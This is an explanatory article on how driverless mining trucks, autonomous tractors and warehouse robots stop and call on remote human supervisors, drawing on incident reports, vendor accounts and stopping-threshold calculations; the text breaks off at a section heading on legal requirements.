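# How Autonomous Tractors, Mining Trucks and Warehouse Robots Call on Remote Human Supervisors

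## What happens when a driverless machine meets something it cannot handle?

Autonomous haul trucks, tractors and warehouse robots do repetitive work with nobody on board, and for most of a shift they need no help. Occasionally, one meets a situation that its normal program does not resolve, and it stops, slows or abandons the task. Such a situation is called an exception, and passing it to a person for a decision or an action is called an escalation. Mines have the longest experience of both. Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* dates Komatsu's first tests to 1990, and *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) dates the first commercial fleets, in Chile and Australia, to 2008. General-purpose AI agents, which are language-model systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks for a user, now face the same choice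 between carrying on, stopping and asking.

A near miss in Western Australia shows how an exception begins. On 15 January 2015, a light vehicle and a driverless haul truck reached the same intersection in an open-pit mine. The light vehicle's driver had a screen that plots the trucks' intended routes, but he could not find this truck's route on it. He was zooming out when the truck's headlights turned towards him, and he braked. The truck's safety system switched to what the mine calls "exception" mode and applied all its brakes. The two vehicles stopped five to ten metres apart. The truck had responded as its designers intended, but it was now idle on a haul road.

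### Six steps from stop to restart

An escalation has six steps, whatever the machine: detect, reach a safe state, notify, diagnose, act, resume.

The machine first has to detect the obstacle. Caterpillar, which makes both trucks and the software that runs them, lists other machines, light vehicles, people on foot and loose debris. Whether an obstacle leads to a call for human help can depend on the system's setting. According to a vendor's description published by Mining Technology, the Vantage obstacle system has two settings. "See-and-Avoid" plans a path around the obstacle without needing approval. "See-and-Stop" brings the vehicle to a safe stopping point and keeps it there until an operator intervenes.

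Next the machine falls back to a safe state, usually standing still with the brakes on. A stopped truck can still be dangerous to approach, because a truck in exception mode may move off again once the cause of the stop disappears. Mines therefore have a separate suspended mode for trucks that people need to approach.

The machine or its control system then notifies the supervisor, who oversees one or more machines from a distance. Mines call this person a controller. On a farm, the supervisor may be whoever has the phone that receives the alerts. John Deere sends an alert through a mobile app when its driverless tractor senses an obstacle or a mechanical fault.

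The supervisor must first diagnose the problem, which requires situation awareness, or knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The machine's sensors may not help much. Pascoe and colleagues, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, found that driverless trucks at one Australian mine could not tell tumbleweed from a lane divider, or either from a vehicle without a tracking unit. A stop for tumbleweed is a false stop, meaning there was no hazard, but the supervisor has to look before anyone can know that. Rough ground can also cause false stops. The reporter in the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* saw a couple of trucks halt only because the road was bad.

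Then somebody acts, and the machine resumes its work. If a person takes the controls, the escalation involves two handovers, from machine to person and back.

### Three ways for a person to step in

In remote assistance, the person answers a question or approves a move, and the machine drives or picks by itself. Sabanto, which automates tractors, gives its customers a procedure for when a tractor stops for an obstacle. The operator checks the live video and clicks "Yes, continue", a button that stays disabled until the software confirms that the video is running. The tractor then ignores its existing detections for 60 seconds and should start moving within a few seconds. The software saves a snapshot from every active camera and logs who gave the order. The operator is supposed to keep watching for at least another minute. Under the instructions, whoever clicks accepts responsibility for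 telling the vehicle it is safe to proceed.

Teleoperation puts a person in direct control of the machine's movement. Underground metal mines use it every day with load-haul-dump machines, low loaders that scoop up broken rock and carry it away. An operator in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, because automation has usually been worst at this step, and then switches the loader to autonomous mode. The loader drives to the dump, empties itself and returns to the next loading point. These handovers happen routinely, even when nothing has gone wrong.

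Field recovery means going to the machine to inspect, free, restart or drive it. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss during one recovery. A communications trailer failed at a Western Australian mine, two driverless trucks stopped, and two operators went out to drive them away manually. Both trucks were in exception mode, held in place by a virtual safety bubble around other vehicles that had lost contact. As the operators were about to board, staff deactivated the last of those vehicles. This removed the bubble, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. The operators had made a mode error, which means acting on a wrong belief about which operating mode a machine is in.

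In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine through a computer and steps in at intervals, while the computer handles the continuous steering and braking. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe semi-autonomous bulldozers that work this way at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The operator assigns a dozer to a strip of ground and makes the first push by teleoperation. The dozer then repeats the push by itself until it finishes the job or completes twelve passes, at which point the operator must reconnect. The twelve-pass limit caps the dozer's neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably before it needs a person. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with one call. Engineers can use these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working. The BBC, which visited a site run by the mining company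 Rio Tinto, reports that the company has about one controller for every 25 trucks.

### The machines

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. Those at Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine take 300 tonnes a trip, and a truck of that class weighs around 500 tonnes when full. Incident summaries in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) record speeds of about 40 and 47 km/h. The trucks share their roads with water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles, most of which carry people. At Greater Nammuldi, every vehicle that enters the gated zone carries precise GPS and logs on to a system that draws a virtual bubble around it, and the trucks slow or stop to keep clear of the bubble. People outside the trucks still need to know where the trucks are going. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety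 Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a controller who directed a truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no sign or marking on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck's path, and the two vehicles collided.

When a truck stops, the amount of haulage a mine loses depends on where it stops. If a 300-tonne truck makes a round trip every half hour (an assumed figure), each idle minute means ten fewer tonnes hauled. The loss is greater if the truck blocks others. In October 2018, one stopped on a pit ramp in Western Australia, and the mine had to route the rest of the traffic past it in a single lane. The worker who came to recover the truck then drove it into the path of another truck.

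John Deere's first driverless tractor product does tillage, the breaking up of soil before planting. Sixteen cameras cover all sides of the tractor, and software takes about 100 milliseconds to classify the ground ahead as safe to drive over or not. The large tractors that Deere equips weigh very roughly ten to thirty tonnes and till at something like 8 to 15 km/h, so they can stop much sooner than a loaded haul truck. A field is usually empty, but it has no gate or radio controller, visitors carry no tracking units, and the farmer may be several kilometres away on another job. A tractor pulling a twelve-metre implement at 10 km/h tills a fifth of a hectare a minute, so a short stop on an ordinary day delays little work. If rain is on the way and nobody responds to a stop until morning, the farmer can miss the dry spell.

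Warehouse robots are broadly either mobile robots, which bring shelves, bins or pallets to people or other machines, or robotic arms, which pick items out of bins and pack them. The common mobile robots move at about walking pace and weigh a few hundred kilograms or less, although driverless forklifts weigh tonnes. Some robots work behind fences that staff enter only to clear a fault, and others share the aisles with pickers on foot. Help is usually a short walk away, so field recovery is much easier than at the bottom of a mine pit. A single stalled robot causes little disruption by itself, but if it blocks an aisle or stops goods reaching a packing station, the people and robots downstream stand idle too.

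### How many there are

Only haul trucks have a regular public count in these sources. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) tracked 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026. The trade publication Mining Technology gives GlobalData's totals for the previous two years.

| July | Worldwide | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
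| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

Nearly all the recent growth has come from China, and it has exceeded the forecasts. In 2025, forecasters expected close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030.

The totals are less certain than they appear. The 2026 figure includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have drivers. GlobalData credited Rio Tinto with 305 trucks in July 2025, while the BBC reported more than 360 in the company's Pilbara mines alone. *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives one Chinese supplier's cumulative shipments, and the trade magazine Skillings reports that another supplier, EACON, says it has delivered more than 3,000. Together, these figures exceed GlobalData's count for the whole of China by about a thousand. Exports may explain some of the gap, and so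 may trucks that have shipped but not started work.

Driverless machines are still a small part of mining. GlobalData estimates in Mining Technology that 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, though the share is well over 10% for haul trucks in Australia. Mines can convert existing trucks instead of buying new ones. According to company figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026), 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material.

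Tractors are at an earlier commercial stage. On an undated product page for its tillage system, Deere says orders "will open up soon". Warehouse robots are far more numerous than autonomous tractors or mining trucks, and Amazon alone announced its millionth in mid-2025.

### What the evidence is worth

The mining evidence is the strongest because much of it concerns real events that mines had to report. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021, 53 of them involving haul trucks. They looked for similar detail in other countries and found none. A search of 91,957 American mine incidents from 2010 to 2020 found none involving automated mining equipment. The detailed record is therefore Australian, although two-thirds of automated haul trucks are now in China.

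The record is also selective. Mines report collisions and near misses, but not a truck that stopped for a tumbleweed, got approval and drove on. The database is therefore useful for learning how escalations fail, but it cannot be used to work out how often they succeed. The summaries are short, and several do not explain the cause. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues discuss the same 53 truck incidents in their 2024 paper, so it offers a second reading of the evidence rather than independent confirmation.

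Driverless trucks have better safety records than manual ones in companies' own figures, though how much better is uncertain. Rio Tinto counted about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so something other than automation may explain part of the difference. For BHP's Jimblebar mine, they cite a study of incidents and report a 90% fall, from 590 to 51 per million hours, over the years when driverless trucks arrived. But the study itself, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), gives averages for the same period of 968 for manual trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of only 11%. Both averages are well above the 590 at the start of the reported fall, so the two sets of figures can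 hardly be measuring the same thing.

Interviews cover what incident reports omit, especially the controllers' workload. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States and interviewed staff at each. The sample is fairly broad for this kind of research, but it includes only mines that were willing to let researchers in.

Farming has no database like the regulator's. Its research consists mostly of experiments in which people supervise simulated tractors, and of economic models whose results depend on assumptions about stops and wages. The rest of the evidence comes from manufacturers' documents. Sabanto's instructions are good evidence of what the "Yes, continue" button does, but they don't show how carefully a tired farmer studies the video before clicking it.

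Most of the public evidence on warehouse robots comes from vendors' accounts of their own products. These accounts are useful on how a robot asks for help, since customers would soon notice a false description. They are less reliable on how often it asks or how long it waits for an answer, because the vendor chooses which site and which month to publish figures for.

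## What makes a machine stop and call a person?

Seven conditions can make a driverless machine stop and call for help: an object it does not recognise, a departure from its permitted lane or field, poor position data, lost communications, a mechanical or implement fault, low confidence in a step of the task, and a routine check-in. In each case, software compares a measurement or count with a limit that an engineer or supervisor chose in advance. How often the machine calls depends on what it can measure and where people set the limit.

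### Objects in the way

John Deere's *Tech@Work* (2022) describes a tractor that detects obstacles with six pairs of stereo cameras, which together cover all sides. The two cameras in a pair view the scene from slightly different places, so an object appears at a slightly different position in each image. The object's distance is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift between the two images in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimetres (assumed figures, not Deere's), an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels and one 40 metres away by only 7.5. Distance estimates are therefore less accurate for objects farther away.

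A neural network then labels every pixel. Miller's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* lists ground, dirt, sky and tree among the labels. The network runs on the tractor, and Deere trains it beforehand on about 500,000 images that people have labelled, out of a collection of 500 million. Classification takes about 100 milliseconds, during which a tractor travelling at 10 km/h moves 28 centimetres. If something is in front of the tractor, the video processor sends a stop request, and the tractor's own controls carry it out. Deere keeps the image that triggered each stop so that engineers can use it for further training.

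Early on, the tractors kept stopping for birds, which did not always fly off once the tractor had halted. Deere's engineers added a class of object called "floaters" and programmed the tractor to drive on when it detects one. This removed one type of false stop without making the tractor less cautious about rocks or people, provided the network does not mislabel a rock as a bird. Deere also has people review some of the images, so some of the remaining false stops never reach the farmer.

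The current version has sixteen cameras instead of twelve and, according to John Deere, classifies images at about the same speed. The tractor now scans for obstacles before it sets off and signals "all clear" if it finds none. The 2022 machine was a single tractor model with a chisel plough, but farmers can now add the system to some tractors and tillage tools they already own. Neither of Deere's descriptions gives the number of stops per hour or the share of stops that were false, so they do not show how much the extra cameras have helped.

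A haul truck's control system tracks site vehicles by the positions they transmit and predicts their paths. To detect everything else, including rocks, banks of earth and visitors' vehicles, the truck relies on radar and on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, in the financial years 2014 to 2018, these sensors could detect an object on the road but not identify it, so trucks stopped for tumbleweed. The mine concentrated on keeping objects off the road.

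### Lanes, positions and radio links

A truck also brakes when it strays from its lane. The control system assigns it a path and reserves a stretch of road for it, and software checks whether the truck's outline has crossed the edge of the lane. In a 2016 incident that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce from the Western Australian database, a truck slid on a freshly watered road and crossed the edge. It steered to correct its path and stayed inside the lane for about 45 metres, then crossed the edge again, which triggered a stop. It braked hard, slid about 20 metres and came to rest about four metres outside its lane.

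Of the 432 driverless-truck incidents at Jimblebar that Pascoe and colleagues coded, 190 were lane breaches, the largest category. The mine recorded only 14 incidents as sudden stops for an object, but obstacles contributed to more than those 14. Some trucks slid out of their lanes when they braked suddenly for an object, and the researchers list a rock or bank of earth as the hazard behind 47 incidents in all.

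Other machines work within a geofence, which is a boundary on a digital map. At the Wilpinjong coal mine, the control system sends a stop command to any semi-autonomous dozer that tries to cross its geofence, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). A boundary can also be too strict for the site. At one underground mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, the loaders had to turn tightly off a spiral ramp. Human drivers had made the turn, sometimes scraping the rock wall, but the automated loaders kept stopping because they came too close to it, and the mine abandoned the project.

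A machine may not stop if its boundary is in the wrong place. In May 2018, an autonomous drill rig in Western Australia crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because the boundary in the control system was incorrect. The software detected nothing wrong, but workers saw the rig coming and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill.

All these checks depend on accurate position data. The margin of error in a satellite fix grows when the machine picks up fewer satellites or loses the correction signal. If a lane leaves 1.5 metres on each side of a truck and the fix could be two metres out (illustrative figures), the software cannot confirm that the truck is in its lane, so the truck should stop. Bad data about another vehicle can have a similar effect. At Jimblebar, the icon for a machine on the control system's map sometimes flipped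 round, and nearby trucks reacted to it. Pascoe and colleagues attribute three incidents to this.

A truck that loses its radio link has to stop, even if its sensors and position fix are good, because it receives permission to use the road and the positions of other vehicles over the network. The two trucks in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* stopped when the communications trailer failed, as the protocol required. At Jimblebar, trucks that lost the network braked immediately, which often made them slide out of their lanes. Lost communications contributed to 38 incidents there, about 9% of the driverless total. Restarting a truck once the link returns can also be dangerous.

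### Faults, doubtful picks and routine check-ins

Software can detect many mechanical faults by comparing its commands with what the machine does. If a Wilpinjong dozer fails to move as expected, it registers a fault, and the operator must select it and restart its automatic work. Slipping tracks can trigger this fault, as can a broken part. Dirt is another common cause of faults. At Northparkes, an Australian mine with semi-autonomous underground loaders, dust built up on the cameras and scanners until the automation failed. The production crews devised a way to dump water on the sensors while the designers were still working on a built-in cleaner.

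Implement faults are harder to detect. A tractor with a broken tine on its tillage tool can keep pulling at normal speed along the right path, and everything the tractor measures about itself may look normal. To detect the break, somebody has to put a sensor on the tool or look at the soil behind it.

A picking robot calls a person more often because it is likely to fail at the job than because it has met a danger. In a typical design, a camera photographs the bin, and software outlines each item and proposes places to grip it. The software scores each grip from 0 to 1, an estimate of the chance that the robot will lift the item and keep hold of it. If the best score is above a threshold, the arm goes ahead. If not, the robot may try another view or another item, and if still no grip reaches the threshold, it sends a picture to a person.

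The threshold is only useful if the scores match actual success rates, so that about ninety of every hundred picks scored 0.9 succeed. Neural networks can give high scores to picks that fail, particularly with items unlike those in their training data, such as a new product in shiny packaging. Engineers need to compare the scores with results, correct the scores, and repeat the process when the stock changes. Otherwise a warehouse may believe its robot calls a person at a 2% risk of failure when the real figure is 10%.

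Scheduled check-ins, such as the Wilpinjong dozers' 12-pass limit, happen whether or not the machine detects a problem. The regulator's reports allow a rough estimate of how long 12 passes take. The strip was 135 metres wide, and the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019) gives a dozer's reversing speed as about 7 km/h. At that speed in both directions, a dozer using the full width would complete 12 passes in about 28 minutes. Shorter pushes would take less time, and pushing a heavy load would take more.

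Conditions can change just after the operator reconnects, so a check-in works best for catching problems that develop slowly, such as a gradual change in the ground. The mine needs a sensor to detect a vehicle that drives into the dozer's path.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Suppose that stopping costs S, whether or not there is a hazard, and that hitting a real hazard costs H. If the probability of a hazard is p, carrying on costs pH on average. Stopping is cheaper when pH is greater than S, which gives the simplest stopping rule:

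stop when p > S/H.

The rule assumes that a stop always prevents the loss. The table applies the rule to three cases, and all its dollar figures are illustrative. The last column gives the number of false stops per real hazard if every stop happened exactly at the threshold.

| Case | Cost of a stop (S) | Cost of hitting a hazard (H) | Stop when the probability exceeds | False stops per real hazard |
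|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul truck on an open road | $40 | $4 million | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Haul truck that blocks a ramp | $400 | $4 million | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Picking robot | $0.10 | $5 | 2 in 100 | 49 |

For the first truck, 100,000 stops at $40 each cost $4 million, the same as one collision, so a mine that follows the rule will accept a very large number of false stops. In practice, many stops happen at probabilities well above the threshold, so the ratio will be lower than the table's, but it can still be very high.

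The tumbleweed problem shows why. Suppose that, of every 1,000 objects a truck cannot identify, 999 are tumbleweeds and one is a visitor's car. The truck can't tell them apart, so each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real hazard. That is a hundred times the truck's threshold, so it stops for all of them. The 999 false stops cost about $40,000, and the one true stop saves $4 million. Raising the threshold would be a bad way to reduce the false stops. A sensor that could distinguish a tumbleweed from a car would remove most of them without making the truck less safe, much as the "floaters" class did for Deere's tractors.

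The picking robot can accept more risk because its mistakes are cheap. With these figures, it should call a person when the chance of a bad pick exceeds 2%, that is, when its best score is below 0.98. If a bad pick cost $50 instead of $5, perhaps because the item was glass, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to be best for every item in a warehouse.

The rule leaves out the danger of the stop itself. If stopping adds an average accident cost of D, the threshold becomes (S + D)/H. Suppose a truck that brakes hard on a dry road has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sliding into something and doing $1 million of damage. D is only $10, and the threshold barely changes. If a wet ramp raises that chance to 1 in 100, D is $10,000, and the threshold rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 400. A truck should already be going slowly on a wet ramp, and it should not brake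 hard there for something that is almost certainly a tumbleweed.

In the early days at Jimblebar, trucks that reached a 20 km/h zone cut their speed from 60 km/h at once, and some slid out of their lanes. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that emergency braking may not be the best response when a truck is already sliding, even if the truck has operated as designed.

The rule also assumes that a person is free to answer each call, but one supervisor may look after many machines, and the others may have to wait while the supervisor deals with one. If each call costs $0.05 in lost work by the other robots, the full cost of a call from the picking robot is $0.15, and its threshold rises from 2% to 3%. That waiting cost varies through the shift, so a threshold that works in a quiet hour may produce too many calls in a busy one. Frequent false stops can also change how carefully people check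 the next call.

### Hazards that cause no call

The stopping rule cannot help with a hazard that the machine does not detect, because the software has no probability to compare with the threshold. On 27 May 2019, a dozer at Wilpinjong reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with a person in it. The excavator was working inside the geofence and had not crossed its boundary, so no boundary alarm sounded. It lacked the dozers' tracking system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other position system. The bank of earth that should have marked off the dozer's strip was also missing.

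The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept trying to reach its programmed coordinates. It stopped only after its tracks had slipped for five seconds, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The operator was unhurt. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports that the mine then added an alarm that sounds when a dozer comes close to an excavator, and an automatic stop if the dozer continues past a second limit.

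Haul trucks have had blind spots too. People at mines told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the trucks' object detection was not effective in reverse and that trucks had hit obstacles behind them. Wet roads have caused far more recorded problems than reversing.

A human driver can see rain and standing water, slow down and warn other drivers over the radio. The trucks at Jimblebar had traction control, which responds once the wheels start to slip, but they could not detect a wet road ahead. Somebody in the pit had to notice that a road was slippery and tell the controller, who had to set a lower speed limit for that stretch. If the rain moved quickly or nobody reported it, the trucks carried on at their usual speed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that many companies are moving controllers to distant operations centres, which makes this communication harder.

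Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that ten of the 53 truck incidents in the Western Australian database involved a loss of traction. In July 2017, an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It began medium braking and slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane. It then left its programmed path, which triggered the hardest braking, and slid into a bank of earth. The event lasted nine seconds. Investigators concluded that the mine had put too much water on the ramp and that the truck had operated as designed. In May 2018, another truck slid round about 90 degrees as it passed from wet ground to dry and rolled onto its cab side.

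Two of the ten incidents ended in collisions between driverless trucks. One happened at Jimblebar in March 2019, after heavy rain. According to AMSJ's *Autonomous mining trucks collide at Jimblebar*, the trucks were travelling at only 27 and 14 km/h. In AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the regulator's director of mine safety says BHP reported that the unloaded truck slid into the loaded one's path as a weather system moved through. Nobody was hurt, but a person in a light vehicle could have been there.

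In the study by Pascoe and colleagues, wet and slippery roads also accounted for 116 of the 432 driverless-truck incidents at Jimblebar (27%), while road conditions accounted for 32 of the 566 incidents involving manually driven trucks (under 6%). Part of this gap may come from how the mine recorded incidents. The control system can detect every lane breach by a driverless truck, but a driver who briefly drifts over the line may not report it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than manual ones. They think it possible, and perhaps probable, that an experienced and alert driver would notice the state of the road and respond in time.

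The physics of braking explains why those speed zones matter so much. If μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, θ the downhill slope, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the braking distance is

v² / [2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)].

Jarrot's *Measuring friction on haul roads* gives a scale on which all vehicles can operate safely above a friction coefficient of 0.45 and conditions are extremely hazardous below 0.25. On a seven-degree descent at 47 km/h, the calculated braking distance is about 27 metres at 0.45 and about 69 metres at 0.25. Halving the speed cuts both distances to a quarter. These simplified figures exclude the time before the brakes take hold, but they show how a stop that is safe on a dry ramp can fail on a wet one.

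Mines often create the slippery surface themselves by spraying haul roads to keep down dust. Jarrot cites evidence that most water-cart operators who control the spray by hand apply too much water. He recommends measuring friction after rain and after grading, and setting a friction target for each ramp and corner. He concedes that few mines take such measurements. He works for a company that makes a friction-measuring app, so he has an interest in the advice.

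More recent systems detect more about the road, but there is little evidence that they detect slipperiness. Global Mining Review's *Kal Tire and Decoda announce strategic alliance* reports on HaulSight, a product from January 2026 that uses lidar and cameras on haul trucks. It alerts the mine's staff to spilled rock, uneven ground and hard jolts, but a road with none of these can still be slippery. *Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems*, a May 2026 review of driverless haulage by Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues, still lists speed zones and road-condition monitoring among the things mines have to plan for in daily operations.

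## Who answers the call, and what may they do?

The first person to respond to a stopped machine may never have seen the site. A Deere tractor sends its pictures to staff at a Deere subsidiary, a haul truck alerts a controller who may work in a distant city, and some picking robots send a photograph of a bin to a remote worker. These people can respond quickly, but they can only approve, redirect or refuse, so someone on site has to do any physical work.

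| Machine | Who answers | How fast | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deere tractor | Deere's reviewers | About 23 seconds in 2022 | Restart the tractor or send it round an object |
| Deere tractor | Farmer, by phone | Whenever the farmer sees the alert | Approve a restart, choose a way round, pause the tractor |
| Deere tractor | Farmer or worker in the field | Travel time | Move the object, restart after a stop for a person or vehicle |
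| Haul truck | Controller | No public figure | Dismiss an object, change routes and speed limits, let the truck resume |
| Haul truck | Field crew | Driving time | Inspect the road, suspend the truck, drive it manually |
| Picking robot | Remote worker | Seconds, by vendors' accounts | Choose the item to pick |
| Warehouse robots generally | Floor staff | Usually a short walk | Free the robot, restart it or finish the job by hand |

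### Deere's reviewers

Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) describes how several people independently review images from Deere's first driverless model when it stops. If they all judge the stop to be false, they restart the tractor, which takes about 23 seconds in all. If there really is an object, the farmer gets an alert and has to make what Deere's engineering director called a business decision about whether to send the tractor round the object, leaving a patch of ground untilled, or drive out and move it. Jensen (2022), in *John Deere Unveils Fully Autonomous Tractor*, adds that the alert includes a picture and that the farmer can approve movement or change the tractor's speed from a phone.

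Requiring every reviewer to agree makes a dangerous restart less likely. If three reviewers would each wrongly clear a real obstacle 5% of the time (both figures are assumptions) and their mistakes were independent, all three would clear the same obstacle about once in 8,000 cases. The true rate must be higher, because they see the same pictures and a post hidden by dust is hidden from all of them. The rule also sends more false stops to the farmer. If each reviewer recognises a false stop 95% of the time, again with independent mistakes, about 14% of false stops will still reach the farmer.

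The reviewing service came from SparkAI, a New York startup that Deere used for a few years and then bought in March 2023. According to The Robot Report, a robot with low confidence sends SparkAI its images and other data. Several people trained for that kind of machine respond, and software combines their answers with its own results, all within seconds. Miller reports that the farmer learns about stops the reviewers clear only from a report at the end of the job. This spares the farmer many interruptions, but it also lets strangers restart an 18-tonne tractor in the farmer's field without telling the farmer first.

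Accounts differ on whether Deere still uses reviewers. Deere's technology chief, Jahmy Hindman, presented the second version of the system at a press event before the CES trade show in January 2025. In Mobility Engineering's *CES 2025*, he says that it is "not augmented" with a teleoperator and that the machine does the job without human intervention. A year later, Kramer (2026), in *What We’ve Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviewed Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at RDO Equipment, a chain of Deere dealers. Zima said that a tractor facing an object it cannot pass sends five pictures to Blue River, the Deere subsidiary that develops the system, where people decide what happens next.

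So the reviewers were still there in January 2026. The two accounts are compatible if Hindman meant only that nobody steers the tractor remotely. Approving a route is remote assistance rather than teleoperation, but it is still human intervention. Zima said Blue River was monitoring the machines "right now", which may mean that Deere intends to stop. He gave no response time, so the only figure is still the 23 seconds from 2022, which was for an older machine.

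Deere calls a stop a "demotion", and who has to act depends on the cause. A tractor that stops for dust restarts by itself when the air clears. If it stops for water, it may try to find a way round. If it stops for an object, the case goes to Blue River, which often has the tractor drive round the object and resume its line on the other side. If it stops for a person or a vehicle, someone has to come back to the field to restart it, even if the pictures look harmless.

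The interview is inconsistent about who directs the tractor when it meets an object. Zima said Blue River's staff approve the way round it, but Kramer, summing up, said the farmer has to tell the tractor what to do. Perhaps the reviewers handle the clear cases and leave the rest to the farmer, as they did in 2022. It matters who gave the order if the tractor then hits something.

Few farms use Deere's autonomy system so far. In *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025), Hindman said the number "would round up to 100". Deere opened orders in 47 states on 3 November 2025, according to Zima. The seven customers of Zima's company covered 13,000 acres with the system that year. In the 2024 season, the tractors had stopped for many things that he thought they should have ignored. Neither Zima nor Deere has said how many stops the reviewers clear, so outsiders cannot tell how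 much of the farmer's freedom depends on the reviewers.

Other suppliers route the calls differently. Sabanto makes its customer responsible for clicking the "Yes, continue" button. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* (2025) describes nearly the opposite arrangement at Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, where trained staff in a remote operations centre watch the tractors as they work and deal with stops for things like a coyote or an irrigation pipe. This is the vendor's account from the product's launch, so it describes what the company planned to do more than what it had done.

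### Who does what in a mine

At a mine, a controller watches the trucks on a screen and is the first to hear of an exception. The controller can change a truck's route, lower the speed limit on a stretch of road, or dismiss an object the truck has detected and let it carry on. A controller who can't tell from the screen whether the object is a tumbleweed or a rock has to ask somebody in the pit who can see the road.

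Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at one Western Australian mine to find out what work was left for people once the trucks had no drivers. The employees described clearing detected objects, building virtual models of the mine, calling trucks into the loading area, and devising local workarounds for situations the designers had not planned for. There was far less truck driving, and new jobs had appeared alongside the old ones. The interviews show that answering the trucks had become a regular part of the job at this mine, but they cannot show how common these tasks are elsewhere.

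The virtual model is the map that the trucks drive by. Someone has to update its roads, intersections, dumps and boundaries as digging changes the pit. The person who builds the map doesn't normally answer calls from trucks, but has a lot of control over where they go, because a truck will treat a wrongly drawn road as a real one. Mismatches between the map and the ground led to both the water-cart collision and the drill rig straying into a work area. Neither machine called for help beforehand, because each was following its map.

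The field crew inspects roads, removes obstacles and recovers trucks. Its members can put a truck into suspended mode and drive it manually. A crew five kilometres away, driving at 40 km/h (assumed figures), would take seven and a half minutes to arrive, and anything behind the truck may have to wait too. Mines do not publish response times for controllers or crews. The excavator operator also instructs the trucks by calling them in to be loaded, but this is a routine part of each trip.

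A weakness of this division of authority is that someone in the control room can change the conditions holding a truck still while a colleague is standing beside it. That is roughly how the two trucks stopped by the failed communications trailer drove off as operators were about to board them. The person on the ground needs to be able to lock the truck in place in a way that no one at a screen can override.

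### Warehouse calls

In warehouses, the remote person often makes a smaller decision. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company whose software guides robotic arms, calls its remote supervisors "crew chiefs". When its confidence in a pick is too low, the software sends an image to a crew chief, who clicks on the item to pick. The robot then plans and carries out the movement itself. The crew chief does not need to know how the arm works. A wrong click usually wastes a few seconds or damages a parcel.

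Magazino, a German maker of mobile robots that fetch goods from shelves, describes three levels of help. The robot first tries to recover by itself. If it fails, a person connects remotely, and if that also fails, someone on the warehouse floor goes to the robot. This order makes sense because each level costs more than the one before. But the first two levels can take so long that a worker could have fixed the problem sooner in person, so each level needs a time limit.

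Some picking systems avoid urgent calls by setting failed items aside, which is not possible with a haul truck stopped on a ramp. After a set number of failed picks, the conveyor takes the item or its bin to a manual station, and the robot moves on to the next one. Because the failed item is no longer in the robot's way, a worker can deal with it later. If a robot handles 1,000 items an hour and gives up on 2% of them, a worker who needs 30 seconds per item will spend ten minutes an hour on the 20 failures.

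These descriptions come from vendors but are probably accurate about the steps, since any customer can watch them. There are no independent figures for how often the robots call or how long they wait. Useful figures would give calls per thousand picks at a named site, and the slowest response times as well as the average. An average of five seconds can include a few ten-minute waits, which leave a packing station idle.

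### Where the law wants a person

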